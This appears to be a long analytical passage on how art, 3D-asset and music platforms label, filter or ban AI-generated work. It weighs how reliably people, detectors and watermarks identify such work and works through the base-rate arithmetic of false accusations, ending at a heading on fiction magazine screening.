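Art sites received large numbers of AI pictures before game stores did, and several built the filter that Steam still lacks. Visitors to a gallery site scroll past hundreds of thumbnails at a time, so these sites label AI pictures and let visitors hide anything with that label.

### How a label and filter work, and where they leak

In June 2023, DeviantArt introduced a setting on its submission page where uploaders must say whether they used AI tools, and a browsing filter that lets visitors see less AI work (*New Label Requirement for AI Artwork*, 2023). If an uploader answers yes, the words "Created using AI tools" appear on the work. The site remembers the answer for the next upload, which saves time, but an artist who paints some pictures and generates others can mislabel one by forgetting to change the setting.

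If the uploader answers no, the site needs other evidence. The easiest place to look is the file itself. Many generators record a picture's origin in its metadata, the hidden information stored with the image, and a platform can read this and add a label.

This works only if the platform looks for the note that a particular generator leaves. In *AI disclosure on social media*, IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, describes a test that the publication Indicator ran in March 2026. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Metadata can also disappear without any intent to deceive, for example when someone uploads a screenshot of a picture.

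A site has more information about pictures made with its own tools than about those made elsewhere. DeviantArt automatically tags the output of its own generator, DreamUp, but in *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp* it could only ask people who used other generators to "tag responsibly".

Sites can also label older work using tags that creators have already added. When the Japanese art site Pixiv launched its AI label in October 2022, it automatically marked older illustrations that their creators had tagged as AI-generated. According to Pixiv's *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022), the site ignored AI tags added by other people, presumably so that nobody could hide a rival's painting by tagging it. Creators could remove a mistaken mark themselves, but this also let dishonest creators remove a correct one.

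DeviantArt also built a detector into its browsing filter to catch AI pictures that their makers had not labelled. It admitted that the detector would miss some. If the detector mistook a painter's work for AI, the painter could lose viewers without finding out why, because the picture might not be labelled.

User reports can catch some of the rest if the site has a way to make them. In April 2026 a customer of Adobe Stock, a picture library, complained that a seller's entire catalogue of unlabelled AI images kept appearing in searches meant to exclude AI, and that Adobe had no feature for reporting them (granaatappelsap, 2026, *Yet again reporting unlabeled AI assets*). This is one customer's account, but any filter that relies on labels can miss unlabelled images.

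Finally, visitors choose whether to filter AI work. Pixiv shows it by default, and the alternative offered at launch, "Display fewer", was not guaranteed to hide all of it. Users who never change the setting see the same mix of AI and other work as before, with labels on some of it.

In *Exploring the Evolvement of Artwork Descriptions in Online Creative Community*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated how much AI work goes unlabelled on DeviantArt. They took a random sample of 235,528 pictures posted between August 2020 and November 2023. To find the AI pictures, they trained image-recognition software on works from before 2021, which they assumed were human-made, and on works whose creators had disclosed AI use. They classed 38,402 pictures as AI-generated, of which 18,143 (47%) had no disclosure.

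Some of those 18,143 pictures were probably human-made. At the error rate it showed in testing, the software would have wrongly flagged a little over 3,000, leaving nearly 15,000. The figure shows how often people leave AI use unmentioned when a site relies mostly on goodwill, not how often they break a rule, because DeviantArt did not require the label until June 2023, near the end of the period. Guo and colleagues suggest that some creators feared hostile comments and others wanted viewers to judge the picture on its merits.

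Small fan sites also receive unlabelled AI art. The editor of Equestria Daily, a *My Little Pony* fan site that posts readers' art, estimated in March 2025 that 90% of its AI submissions were "completely unlabeled". That estimate can include only the AI pictures that the editor recognised. According to Equestria Daily (2025), looking for typical AI mistakes no longer worked well, so the editor was tracking new image models and comparing submissions with the galleries of artists whose style they resembled.

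### ArtStation's two tags

Artists want the sites that host their work to stop AI companies from training models on their pictures, and to stop generated pictures from pushing theirs out of view. These demands call for separate rules, one on what outsiders may do with a picture and one on what members may upload. A site can be strict about one and relaxed about the other, as ArtStation was for years.

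ArtStation hosts the portfolios of many artists who work in games and film, and studios recruit from it, so they are less likely to find artists who leave. Plunkett (2026), who ran an art feature at the games site Kotaku for over a decade, estimates in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that 90 to 95% of the feature's portfolio links led to ArtStation.

In December 2022, ArtStation members who were complaining that the site would not filter AI pictures filled its trending page with copies of an anti-AI logo by the illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov. Some cancelled their paid subscriptions. ArtStation began filtering out the protest images more aggressively, according to The Mary Sue's *'Enough': Artists Go Viral After Firing Back at ArtStation's New Policy*, an article firmly on the artists' side.

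ArtStation's main concession was to let artists opt out of AI training. *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) describes a "NoAI" tag that artists could add to one project or their whole portfolio. The tag put an instruction in the page's code telling AI systems not to use the work, and ArtStation changed its terms to forbid companies from training image generators on tagged pictures. But the instruction could not stop a program from copying the page, and PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* noted that it was unclear how ArtStation would detect anyone who ignored it.

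Nanitchkov wanted the tag switched on for everyone. ArtStation refused, saying it did not want to become a "gatekeeper" whose terms stifled AI research. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games owned the site at the time, wrote much the same in comments that Game Developer quoted, adding that a default ban would prohibit uses that copyright law might allow as fair use. ArtStation's position was that artists who did nothing had neither allowed nor forbidden training, and that the courts would have to decide.

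That position suited artists who were happy to let AI companies use their work. It was much worse for people who had stopped visiting the site or had never heard of the tag, because a developer could copy their pictures before they found out. DeviantArt had gone through the same argument a month earlier. It first made members who objected to training fill in a form for staff to review, then backed down a day later, according to AI Business' *DeviantArt Unveils AI Image Generation, Then Backtracks*. DeviantArt switched the protection on by default, as described in its *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022), while ArtStation took almost four years to do the same.

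ArtStation at first only encouraged artists who posted work to be open about their software. By February 2023 it had added a filter, described in ArtStation's *AI Filters*, that let visitors hide AI work on the homepage, in search results and in the site's shops. The homepage filter removed anything that its creator had tagged "CreatedWithAI" or had listed as made with generative software. Sellers in the shops had the option to declare AI use. The whole system relied on creators to disclose their use of AI.

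ArtStation could have checked users' AI labels more easily than most sites. Its *AB-587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed with the state of California, says that a human moderator looked at every portfolio project after it went up, but that shop products were reviewed only if someone reported them. Moderators could mark a project as mature, take it down or ban the user, and they removed 2,913 projects in the last three months of 2023. The report does not list adding a missing AI tag among their options, and it sorts users' complaints under spam, inappropriate content and copyright. ArtStation apparently did not ask moderators to check the labels.

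In August 2026, Epic sold ArtStation to KitBash, which sells ready-made 3D models and materials (Epic Games, *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, 2026). Early in September, KitBash switched NoAI on for every new upload and applied it to existing portfolios. It also hired the internet company Cloudflare to identify and block known AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, but let ordinary search engines in so that recruiters could find artists. Blocking is stronger than tagging because it doesn't depend on the crawler's owner obeying, although ArtStation acknowledged that nothing could make public pictures impossible to copy.

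In the same announcement, ArtStation also conceded the protesters' other complaint. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the company admitted its CreatedWithAI label and filters had not done enough to keep generated images from overwhelming the site's search and discovery pages. The company promised better tools but did not say what they would be or when they would arrive.

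ArtStation still allows AI art. Creative Bloq reported that when an artist on X asked why the company didn't simply ban it, ArtStation replied that it was working out how to handle "complex workflows without hurting artists". That is a real difficulty for partly AI-generated work, but it doesn't explain why ArtStation allows wholly generated pictures, since a ban on those would leave most mixed work alone.

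Plunkett summarized artists' reactions as ranging between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". "Too late" seems fair when it comes to training, since AI companies had had years to copy older portfolios and a new tag cannot remove a picture from a model. A better filter could still help artists who upload new work. Artists also have more choice of platforms than they did in 2022. The rival portfolio site Cara, which keeps generated images out of portfolios, grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days when artists were angry with Meta over AI.

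### Labels at DeviantArt and Pixiv, bans at Newgrounds and Fur Affinity

Newgrounds, a long-running site for amateur animation, games and art, and Fur Affinity, which hosts art of animal characters, both banned AI-generated art in 2022. DeviantArt decided against a ban. Its marketing chief, Liat Gurwicz, called a ban "a temporary Band-Aid" in Gizmodo's *DeviantArt has a plan to keep its users art somewhat safe* (2022). She argued that a ban would force the site to judge whether a work was AI when, for example, an artist had generated the background and drawn the rest by hand.

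Both sites with bans have rules that cover her example, so artists can find out before they start whether it is allowed. Newgrounds lets an artist put a generated background behind a hand-drawn character if they disclose it. Fur Affinity prohibits the same picture because it excludes work made with AI generators and anything derived from it.

DeviantArt requires a label on work that is entirely or primarily AI-generated, but not on a digital painting with a "small, insignificant" AI element in the background. An artist whose generated background fills half the canvas has to decide whether the work needs the label. In the site's other examples, a generated portrait needs the label even after touching up, as does a story that ChatGPT drafted and a person edited. An illustration based on an idea or colour palette from an AI tool doesn't need one.

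Mistakes do less harm under a labeling rule than under a ban, however. If DeviantArt wrongly labels a picture as AI-generated, the artist loses some viewers, whereas Fur Affinity would remove the picture. That is probably the best reason for a very large general site to prefer labels. DeviantArt also had a commercial reason, since it could hardly ban generated pictures while running its own image generator, DreamUp.

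Pixiv (2022) compared AI to earlier technologies such as drawing software and 3D tools, expected its use to spread, and had "no plans to ban AI-generated artwork completely". It gave AI work separate rankings, which keep labelled AI pictures out of the main charts even for visitors who haven't filtered them out. Attention is scarce on such a site, and Kim, Jin and Lee found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrations on Pixiv received fewer bookmarks after AI arrived there.

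In May 2023, Pixiv (2023) made its AI label compulsory and reserved the right to add it to any work it could "objectively judge" to be made by AI. It also banned users from posting so much that they monopolised the page, and from repeatedly copying a particular artist's style in a way that could harm the artist. Moderators can enforce the volume rule by counting uploads, without deciding whether AI made them.

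The company also barred AI work from Pixiv Requests, where fans commission pictures, and from pixivFANBOX, where they pay artists a regular subscription. AI work in the free gallery only needs a label. This division seems sensible, because a fan who commissions an AI picture has paid for work the artist didn't do, while a gallery visitor loses only a second or two on an unlabelled one.

### Shops for 3D models and design materials

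Customers of online shops that sell 3D models, textures and design templates, like buyers of assets on itch.io, may be held to someone else's AI rule when they use what they bought. The design shop Creative Market asks sellers to answer yes or no to whether they used generative AI as the main means of making a product "or one of its key features". Including key features helps buyers who have promised a client human-made work, because they need to know about a generated centrepiece even if a person designed everything around it.

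Cubebrush, which sold nearly 150,000 assets in 2025, uses labels to make AI products almost impossible to find. According to Thacker (2025), in *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*, staff used to hide these products by hand. Since May 2025, sellers have had to tag them, and the site automatically removes tagged products from search results and the seller's own shop page, so customers can reach them only through a direct link. Cubebrush deletes mislabelled products and permanently bans shops that keep mislabelling them.

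The arrangement saves staff time but gives sellers a strong reason to lie. A product loses nearly all its visitors when it is tagged, so a seller benefits from leaving the tag off until someone notices. The threat of a permanent ban is meant to outweigh that benefit, and it should work on established sellers with a large catalogue to lose. Cubebrush has some protection from other sellers because it also rejects people with AI portfolios when they apply to open a shop, which is easier than policing them once they are selling.

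Flipped Normals removes all AI-generated content, including free products. Thacker's May 2025 comparison of other marketplaces shows that a shop's rule on selling AI work is a poor guide to its rule on AI training.

| Marketplace | Does it sell AI-made products? | Does it license sellers' work for AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fab and ArtStation Marketplace | Yes, with a tag | No |
| TurboSquid | No | Yes, unless the seller opts out |
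| CGTrader | It has no explicit ban, but sellers must guarantee "original work" | Yes, unless the seller opts out |

TurboSquid's policies look odd together from an artist's point of view. Sellers don't compete with AI products in the shop, but their 3D models may help train a generator that competes with them everywhere else. A seller who cares mainly about training would be better off at a shop that permits AI products.

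3DShards, a smaller 3D shop, tried labels and filters and then gave them up. On 13 April 2026 it stopped accepting new products made with AI at any stage. Its notice attributes the change to "a collective decision made by all our vendors". A customer copied the notice into MargyThunderstorm's *Seriously?* (2025), a long-running thread on the forum of Renderosity, another 3D shop. The ban is one of the few commercial AI rules that the people bound by it claim to have made. They also benefit from it, because it keeps out cheaper competitors.

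Older AI products stay on sale at 3DShards so that customers can keep using what they have bought. Each one lists where its maker used AI, such as in the textures or the shape of the model, and the shop asks customers to report anything it has missed. Buyers can therefore still filter out the older AI products, but they have to trust sellers about the new ones.

Etsy, the large marketplace for handmade goods and craft supplies, has a more divided interest in AI-generated content than these specialist shops. Gao and colleagues list it among the companies that have introduced their own generative AI tools, in Etsy's case for its sellers.

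### Bandcamp's reports and Deezer's detector

Bandcamp fans usually buy albums from particular musicians, and the site's January 2026 ban on AI music relies heavily on those fans to report suspected violations. Ars Technica reported that Bandcamp reserved the right to remove anything "on suspicion of being AI generated". The company also prohibited using AI to impersonate other artists or styles.

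Because Bandcamp can remove music on suspicion, it doesn't have to prove how someone made a recording, which would often be impossible. But musicians who make strange or repetitive electronic music by hand risk having their work wrongly removed, and they may have trouble showing that a suspicion is mistaken. Malicious reports are also hard to tell from honest ones.

Listeners also struggle to recognize AI music by sound alone. According to Deezer (2026), 97% could not tell it from human music in a blind test. Bandcamp's users have other clues, such as a new account that releases an album every day or an artist with no presence outside the site. Their reports probably catch careless mass uploaders more often than a patient person with one convincing fake band.

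Deezer, a French streaming service, has run its own detector on incoming music since January 2025. In June 2025 it began tagging tracks the detector identifies as fully AI-generated. It leaves them in the catalogue but keeps them out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* describes the tags as giving listeners "full visibility" into what they hear.

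The detector has also let Deezer publish counts that a site relying on declarations cannot make. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of new music. By November, the figures were 50,000 and 34%, according to another release from Deezer (2025). The share had reached 44% by April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

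By these numbers, Deezer received very roughly 80,000 other tracks a day in September 2025 and perhaps 90,000 a year later. As on Steam, AI work has so far added to human work more than it has replaced it.

Few people listen to AI-generated music. It accounts for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Streaming services pay according to how often a track is played, so a fraudster can upload thousands of generated songs and have automated accounts play each one a modest number of times. If the same share of fraud held in 2026, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would make up well under 1% of all streams on Deezer.

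Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations must help keep the share low, since a listener is unlikely to come across an unknown track any other way. But it is probably not the only reason, because most new songs by unknown humans also get very few plays. The rule can do little about the fraud, because automated accounts don't need recommendations. To address the fraud, Deezer has to identify false plays, which is a separate job from identifying AI music.

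Spotify has also used its recommendations to limit what it calls slop and spam. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, reported in October that the company had removed 50 million such tracks from recommendations, though it had not necessarily deleted them. This is a cautious penalty for a streaming service. If Spotify misjudges a song, the musician keeps it online and can still share a link, but loses the chance of new listeners, perhaps without noticing.

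Deezer says its detector is 99.8% accurate, but that figure applies to a narrower task than the one Bandcamp gives its users. The detector looks for music that is entirely AI-generated, particularly by the popular generators Suno and Udio. Deezer can extend it to similar tools if it has enough examples of their output, and reports progress in recognising music from generators the detector has not been trained on. Deezer does not promise to tag a song with a human singer over a generated backing track. Bandcamp's ban on music made "in substantial part" by AI may well cover such a song, so its staff have to judge cases that Deezer does not.

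## How reliably people and software recognise AI-generated work

Few rule-makers have their own detector, as Deezer does. Most look at a suspect work, perhaps run it through a commercial detector, and decide whether it seems machine-made. They can miss AI-generated work or mistake human work for AI-generated work (a false positive). Overall accuracy figures combine these two errors, although a false positive does far more harm to the person accused.

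### How moderators judge a suspect post

The fifteen Reddit moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 mostly used rules of thumb. Twelve looked for telltale patterns in the post itself. Six checked the poster's history, where a sudden change in writing style can be a warning sign. Four looked for the usual signs of a spam account, such as its age. Four compared the post with the way regular members write, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. On r/museum, for example, a picture credited to an unknown sixteenth-century French academic painter looks suspicious because nobody expects to discover one.

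Subject knowledge is probably the safest of these cues, because moderators should remove a false answer whoever wrote it. Unusual style is riskier, because newcomers don't yet know how regulars write and people writing in a second language may sound stiff. Lloyd and colleagues were concerned that most of the moderators trusted their methods and seemed unaware of any bias in them.

The moderators found the work slow, and three said that AI had added to their workload. Four relied on Reddit's own tools, especially AutoModerator, a program that scans every new post for cues the moderators have set. Seven shared the work with ordinary members, which saves time but encourages accusations. A moderator of a political subreddit complained that members were accusing each other of posting AI comments, and considered this uncivil.

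Six moderators pasted suspect posts into outside detectors, but they tended to treat the result as a hint. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts tested a bot to run detectors on every post but never put it to use. One detector flagged every poem as AI, apparently because poems are short.

Moderators also seldom learn whether they were right to remove a post, and they never find out about the AI-generated posts they miss, so their confidence is weak evidence that their methods work. The interviews took place when chatbot writing was much easier to recognise than it is now.

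### People looking at pictures

In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people completed a Microsoft team's online quiz, which showed them 15 images one at a time and asked whether each was real. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that 62% of some 287,000 answers were correct. About two-thirds of the images shown were AI-generated, so a player who called every image AI-generated would have done slightly better.

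The three images that people most often misjudged in the quiz were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for the hardest, a picture of American soldiers in Afghanistan with unusual light and a helicopter whose blades seem frozen. Photographers and artists with a striking style may therefore have their work mistaken for AI-generated images. Roca and colleagues expect people to do worse on images from newer generators.

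People's scores at recognising AI images depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) picked difficult Midjourney images, and 165 people scored 54%, barely better than guessing. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes a test in which more than 50,000 people recognised 76% of the AI images but misjudged 26% of the real photographs. People did better when they looked for longer, so a moderator who studies a picture should do better than a fan who is scrolling past it.

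These tests used mostly photographic images. The best-known comparison for art is *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because its AI pictures came from generators current around the start of 2024. The researchers collected 280 works by human artists in seven styles and generated 350 matching pictures. They showed samples to 177 untrained people, 3,803 professional artists and 13 expert artists experienced in spotting AI, and ran the same collection through several detectors.

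| Who or what judged | Overall accuracy | Human art wrongly called AI | AI pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive (commercial detector) | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Optic (commercial detector) | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty (commercial detector) | 73% | 67% | 5% |

Professional artists were far less likely than untrained people to miss AI pictures or to mistake human work for AI. Among the professionals, the experts' greater experience helped mainly with finding AI pictures, and they wrongly accused human artists nearly as often as the others did. They had learned to look for small inconsistencies, which human artists also make. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, experts took a slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch as a sign of AI, then later attributed it to a human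 artist's inattention. Hobby communities include many people who are still learning to draw, so false accusations may be more common there than in a test built around skilled artists.

The detectors differed even more than the people did. A moderator who used Illuminarty would have accused two-thirds of the human artists, while one who used Hive would have accused none. Optic was 91% accurate overall but flagged a quarter of the human art as AI-generated.

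Combining software with an expert's judgement can make detection less accurate. When Ha and colleagues paired the detector Hive with one expert and accepted the answer given with more confidence, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 98% to 92%, and the combination wrongly flagged 8% of the human art as AI-generated. They still recommend using both, partly because people can alter generated work to get it past a detector.

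Liking a picture also seems to make people more likely to think a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 blog test in which 11,123 people tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI art. The median score was 60%. People called their favourite picture human 77% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 55% of the time. The link appeared for all 50 pictures, both human and AI-generated.

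Disliking AI art did little to stop people from mistaking it for human work. In every group, from the most hostile to the most favourable, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. The test can't show whether believing a picture was human-made led people to admire it, or the reverse. Either way, moderators should be wary of concluding that a machine made a picture because they find it ugly.

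### Software and the newest image generators

Detectors learn from examples, so they work best on pictures from the generators they were trained on. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on human paintings and the output of two older generators. The best detector misclassified about 0.3% of new pictures from the same sources. When tested on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it missed 43% of the AI pictures, and the weakest of the five missed 58%.

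In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, the best detector still wrongly flagged only 0.2% of human art. If other detectors fail in the same way, a community that uses an outdated detector will let through more AI work but won't necessarily wrongly accuse more artists. On average, the detectors missed about two-thirds of the AI pictures in a realist style but only a quarter of those that imitated Japanese woodblock prints. These were simple detectors built for the experiment, and a company that regularly retrains its software should do better.

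Commercial detectors also have trouble with current generators. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 fake notices, certificates, screenshots and similar images made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, along with 450 real ones. Hive caught 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real images. Sightengine caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5.6%, and AI or Not, the service that Ha and colleagues called Optic, caught 54% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. A majority vote of human judges caught 63% but wrongly flagged 27%.

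These rates are for fake certificates and may not carry over to paintings in an art contest. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, also found that existing research detectors did worse on images from GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 than on older collections. Current generators leave much weaker traces in the picture. Small edits to a real image are especially hard to detect because any traces are confined to one spot. A ban on any AI use covers such edits, including the imaginary illustrator's removal of the lamp-post with generative fill.

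A moderator without a specialist detector can show a portrait to a general chatbot, which now works better than asking a person. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a test of 19 models on real photographs and on AI versions from July 2025. The models' stated confidence was mostly useless for judging whether they were right. Their explanations fit their verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong, so a fluent explanation about odd lighting should carry no weight as evidence.

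Chatbots did much worse on the fake documents. The 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested caught an average of 31% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17% of the real images, but results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 70% of the fakes with 4% false positives, while a small Llama model wrongly flagged 80% of the real images. Newer models have since come out, and a community that wants to use one would need to test it on work whose origin it already knows.

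### Readers and detectors of text

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to distinguish magazine and newspaper articles from AI-written articles with the same titles. Four readers who never used chatbots, or did not use them for writing, were quite confident in their judgements, but they caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI.

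In the same round, five people who frequently use chatbots for writing tasks caught an average of about 93% of the AI-generated articles, with few false positives. They then judged more articles, including ones by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, some of which had been reworked to sound human. Over five rounds, their majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles and never labelled a human-written article as AI-generated.

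The full title of Russell and colleagues' paper describes people who often write with ChatGPT as accurate and robust detectors, which somewhat overstates how common this skill is. They recruited ten more people with chatbot and editing experience to join their first successful reader, but only four passed the entry tests, so using ChatGPT a lot was evidently not enough. The later rounds were still a fair test of the five chosen readers because they used new articles.

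Even a proven expert could make many errors when judging alone. One of the five treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a model none of the five had seen. Another mistook 30% of the human-written articles in one round for AI-generated ones. The majority vote worked because the readers noticed different things, such as stock vocabulary, unnatural quotations or a lack of specific detail, and rarely made the same mistake.

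Such a panel is expensive. Each reader judged 8 to 12 articles an hour, including writing an explanation for each verdict, and cost about $2.82 per article. At those rates, five people would need a total of more than 400 hours to judge 1,000 short entries, at a cost of around $14,000. This could be practical for a contest's shortlist, but not for every post on a subreddit.

Commercial detectors are much cheaper than the panel, and the best was nearly as accurate. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles over the five rounds and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged only one of 150 human articles. GPTZero caught every unaltered article by GPT-4o but only 77% of those by o1-pro, so text detectors can also become less accurate when a new model appears.

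All these articles were non-fiction in edited English, which limits what a fiction editor can learn from them. In a small trial with stories from r/WritingPrompts, the readers without chatbot experience did slightly better, catching 63%. The human stories were easy to recognise by superficial features, such as "u" for "you" or passages in capitals, which a writer would have removed before submitting to a magazine.

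Published tests of text detectors on 2026 models are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. GPT-4o is one of the older models in Russell's test, so expert readers could recognise articles by a model that usually fooled people in conversation. It is unclear whether they could do the same with today's models, so rule-makers can't safely assume that the 2025 figures still hold.

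### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Some works carry direct evidence of their origin. One kind is provenance metadata, a record in the file that some platforms read to label AI pictures. It may include a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has changed it. Another kind is a watermark, a pattern in the work itself. An image generator can add one by adjusting the random noise from which it builds the picture. A chatbot can add one by slightly favouring certain words, in a pattern too faint for readers to notice but clear to a program designed to detect it.

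An intact mark is good evidence that somebody used AI, and unlike a detector's score, it doesn't depend on how the work looks. But it may not show how much of the work AI made. An artist who used AI to fill in one corner could have the same kind of mark as someone who generated the entire picture, so a community that limits the amount of AI in a work would still have to ask the artist how much they used.

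The absence of an AI mark doesn't show whether a person or a machine made a work, because many AI works have no mark. Ha and colleagues note that somebody has to modify the generator to add a watermark. Russell and colleagues note that watermarking text requires the cooperation of the company behind the model, and companies that see no benefit can decline. Thakur and colleagues point out that reposted or edited pictures may also lack metadata. A human artist's scan may have no provenance record either. An accused artist therefore can't clear their name by showing that a file has no AI mark, and missing metadata isn't a sign of guilt.

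### Why the share of AI work matters

The share of works that are AI-generated, called the base rate, is at least half in most tests. It may be much smaller in a real contest, and then even a good detector wrongly flags a surprising number of human-made works.

Suppose a contest receives 1,000 entries, 50 of them AI-generated. The organisers use a detector that catches 90% of AI work and wrongly flags 2% of human work. It flags 45 AI entries and 19 of the 950 human ones, so about 30% of the 64 flagged entries are human work. An organiser who read "2% false positives" on the company's website might have expected only 2% of the flagged entries to be human work.

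The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of AI work that the detector catches and *f* the share of human work it wrongly flags, is:

innocent share of flagged works = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *d b*)

The same detector's flags are much more reliable when more of the entries are AI-generated. If 38% were, the share that the fiction magazine Clarkesworld reported during its flood of AI stories in 2023, the detector would flag 342 AI entries and about 12 human ones, so only 3.5% of the flagged entries would be human-written.

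In a community with very little AI work, most flagged artists would be innocent: about four out of five if AI work made up 0.5% of posts. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) found that members of 57 art communities had declared or suspected AI in fewer than 0.5% of image posts up to the end of 2023. The true share was higher if members overlooked some AI posts, and it has probably risen since.

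A successful ban can therefore make a detector's flags less trustworthy. As honest members stop posting AI work, the share of AI work falls, but the detector still wrongly flags 2% of human work. Checking metadata first has a similar effect. If it exposed 25 of the contest's 50 AI entries, the detector would correctly flag about 22 or 23 of the other 25 and wrongly flag the same 19 human entries as before, so nearly half of the entrants it flagged would be innocent.

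The table below applies some of the measured error rates to the contest with 50 AI entries and 950 human ones. The rates come from different material, so the rows can't be used as a ranking.

| Source of the error rates | AI entries caught | Human entries wrongly flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| Hive, fake documents (Yang and colleagues) | 38 | 9 | 19% |
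| AI or Not, fake documents (Yang and colleagues) | 27 | 64 | 70% |
| Expert artists, 2024 art (Ha and colleagues) | 43 | 197 | 82% |
| Human majority vote, fake documents (Yang and colleagues) | 32 | 257 | 89% |

The experts would probably accuse fewer people than this if they knew AI entries were rare. Even so, human judgment is a poor basis for accusing someone of using AI when few entrants do.

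### What a flag can justify

Sorting a review queue is the easiest use of a detector to defend. In the first example, the organisers could look at the 64 flagged entries before the other 936, which would contain only five AI works. A false positive does not harm an innocent entrant if a person still reads the entry with an open mind. But if flagged entries go to the back of a queue that nobody finishes, they are in effect rejected because of the detector's result.

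Missed AI works matter more if organisers treat every unflagged entry as cleared. The best detector in Thakur's test missed 43% of AI pictures, and at that rate it would let through 21 or 22 of the 50 AI pictures. Organisers could catch more by lowering the score at which the detector flags an entry, but it would then flag more human-made work, which they would have to check. Thakur and colleagues suggest choosing the score to suit the use, and keeping the false positive rate very low where a mistake would label an artist's work as synthetic.

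A flag can also justify a private question, such as a request for sketches or drafts. Organisers should word it as a routine check, since there is a 30% chance that the entrant is innocent. At the rates in the AI or Not row, they would have to question 64 honest people to find 27 others, but even that might be tolerable if answering took a minute. The answer also needs to relate to the disputed work. Some communities ask an accused artist to draw live, but according to *But Can You Draw It Live?*, a livestream cannot prove how the artist made an earlier picture.

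None of these error rates supports banning a person on a detector's result alone. Even at the 38% base rate, the contest would ban about 12 innocent people. Hive made no false accusations in a test of 280 pictures, and Russell's readers made none in a test of 150 articles, but both tests are too small to rule out a true rate of 1%.

Prolific creators are at particular risk of false flags. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-made pictures at random, an artist who uploads 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. The errors are unlikely to be random, however. A detector that often misclassifies a particular style may repeatedly flag an artist who works in it, and moderators could easily mistake the repeated flags for proof of AI use.

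A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks with the example's error rates would both flag fewer than one of the 950 human entries on average, while still catching about 40 of the 50 AI ones. But two detectors trained on similar pictures may misjudge the same painting, and a moderator who has already seen a high score is no longer an independent judge. Running several detectors and treating a work as AI-generated if any of them flags it is worse still. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 2% of human works, nearly one human work in ten would be flagged by at least one of them.

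The harm done by false accusations depends on the penalty as well as on the share of accused people who are innocent. Deezer's detector works under favourable conditions, because about half of the service's new music is AI-generated. If it wrongly tagged 0.2% of human-made tracks, roughly 180 tracks a day would be removed from recommendations. Those would be a small share of all tags, and the musicians could recover if they could get the tags removed quickly. Permanently banning those musicians would be much harder to justify.

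## Screening submissions at fiction magazines

Fiction magazines that accept unsolicited stories reject nearly all of them. Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine that Neil Clarke started in 2006, received 14,805 stories in 2025, and 179 got past the first round, according to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026). Assistants known as slush readers do much of the first reading, and someone has to open every story, AI-generated or not, and read enough of it to decide whether to reject it.

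### The flood of early 2023

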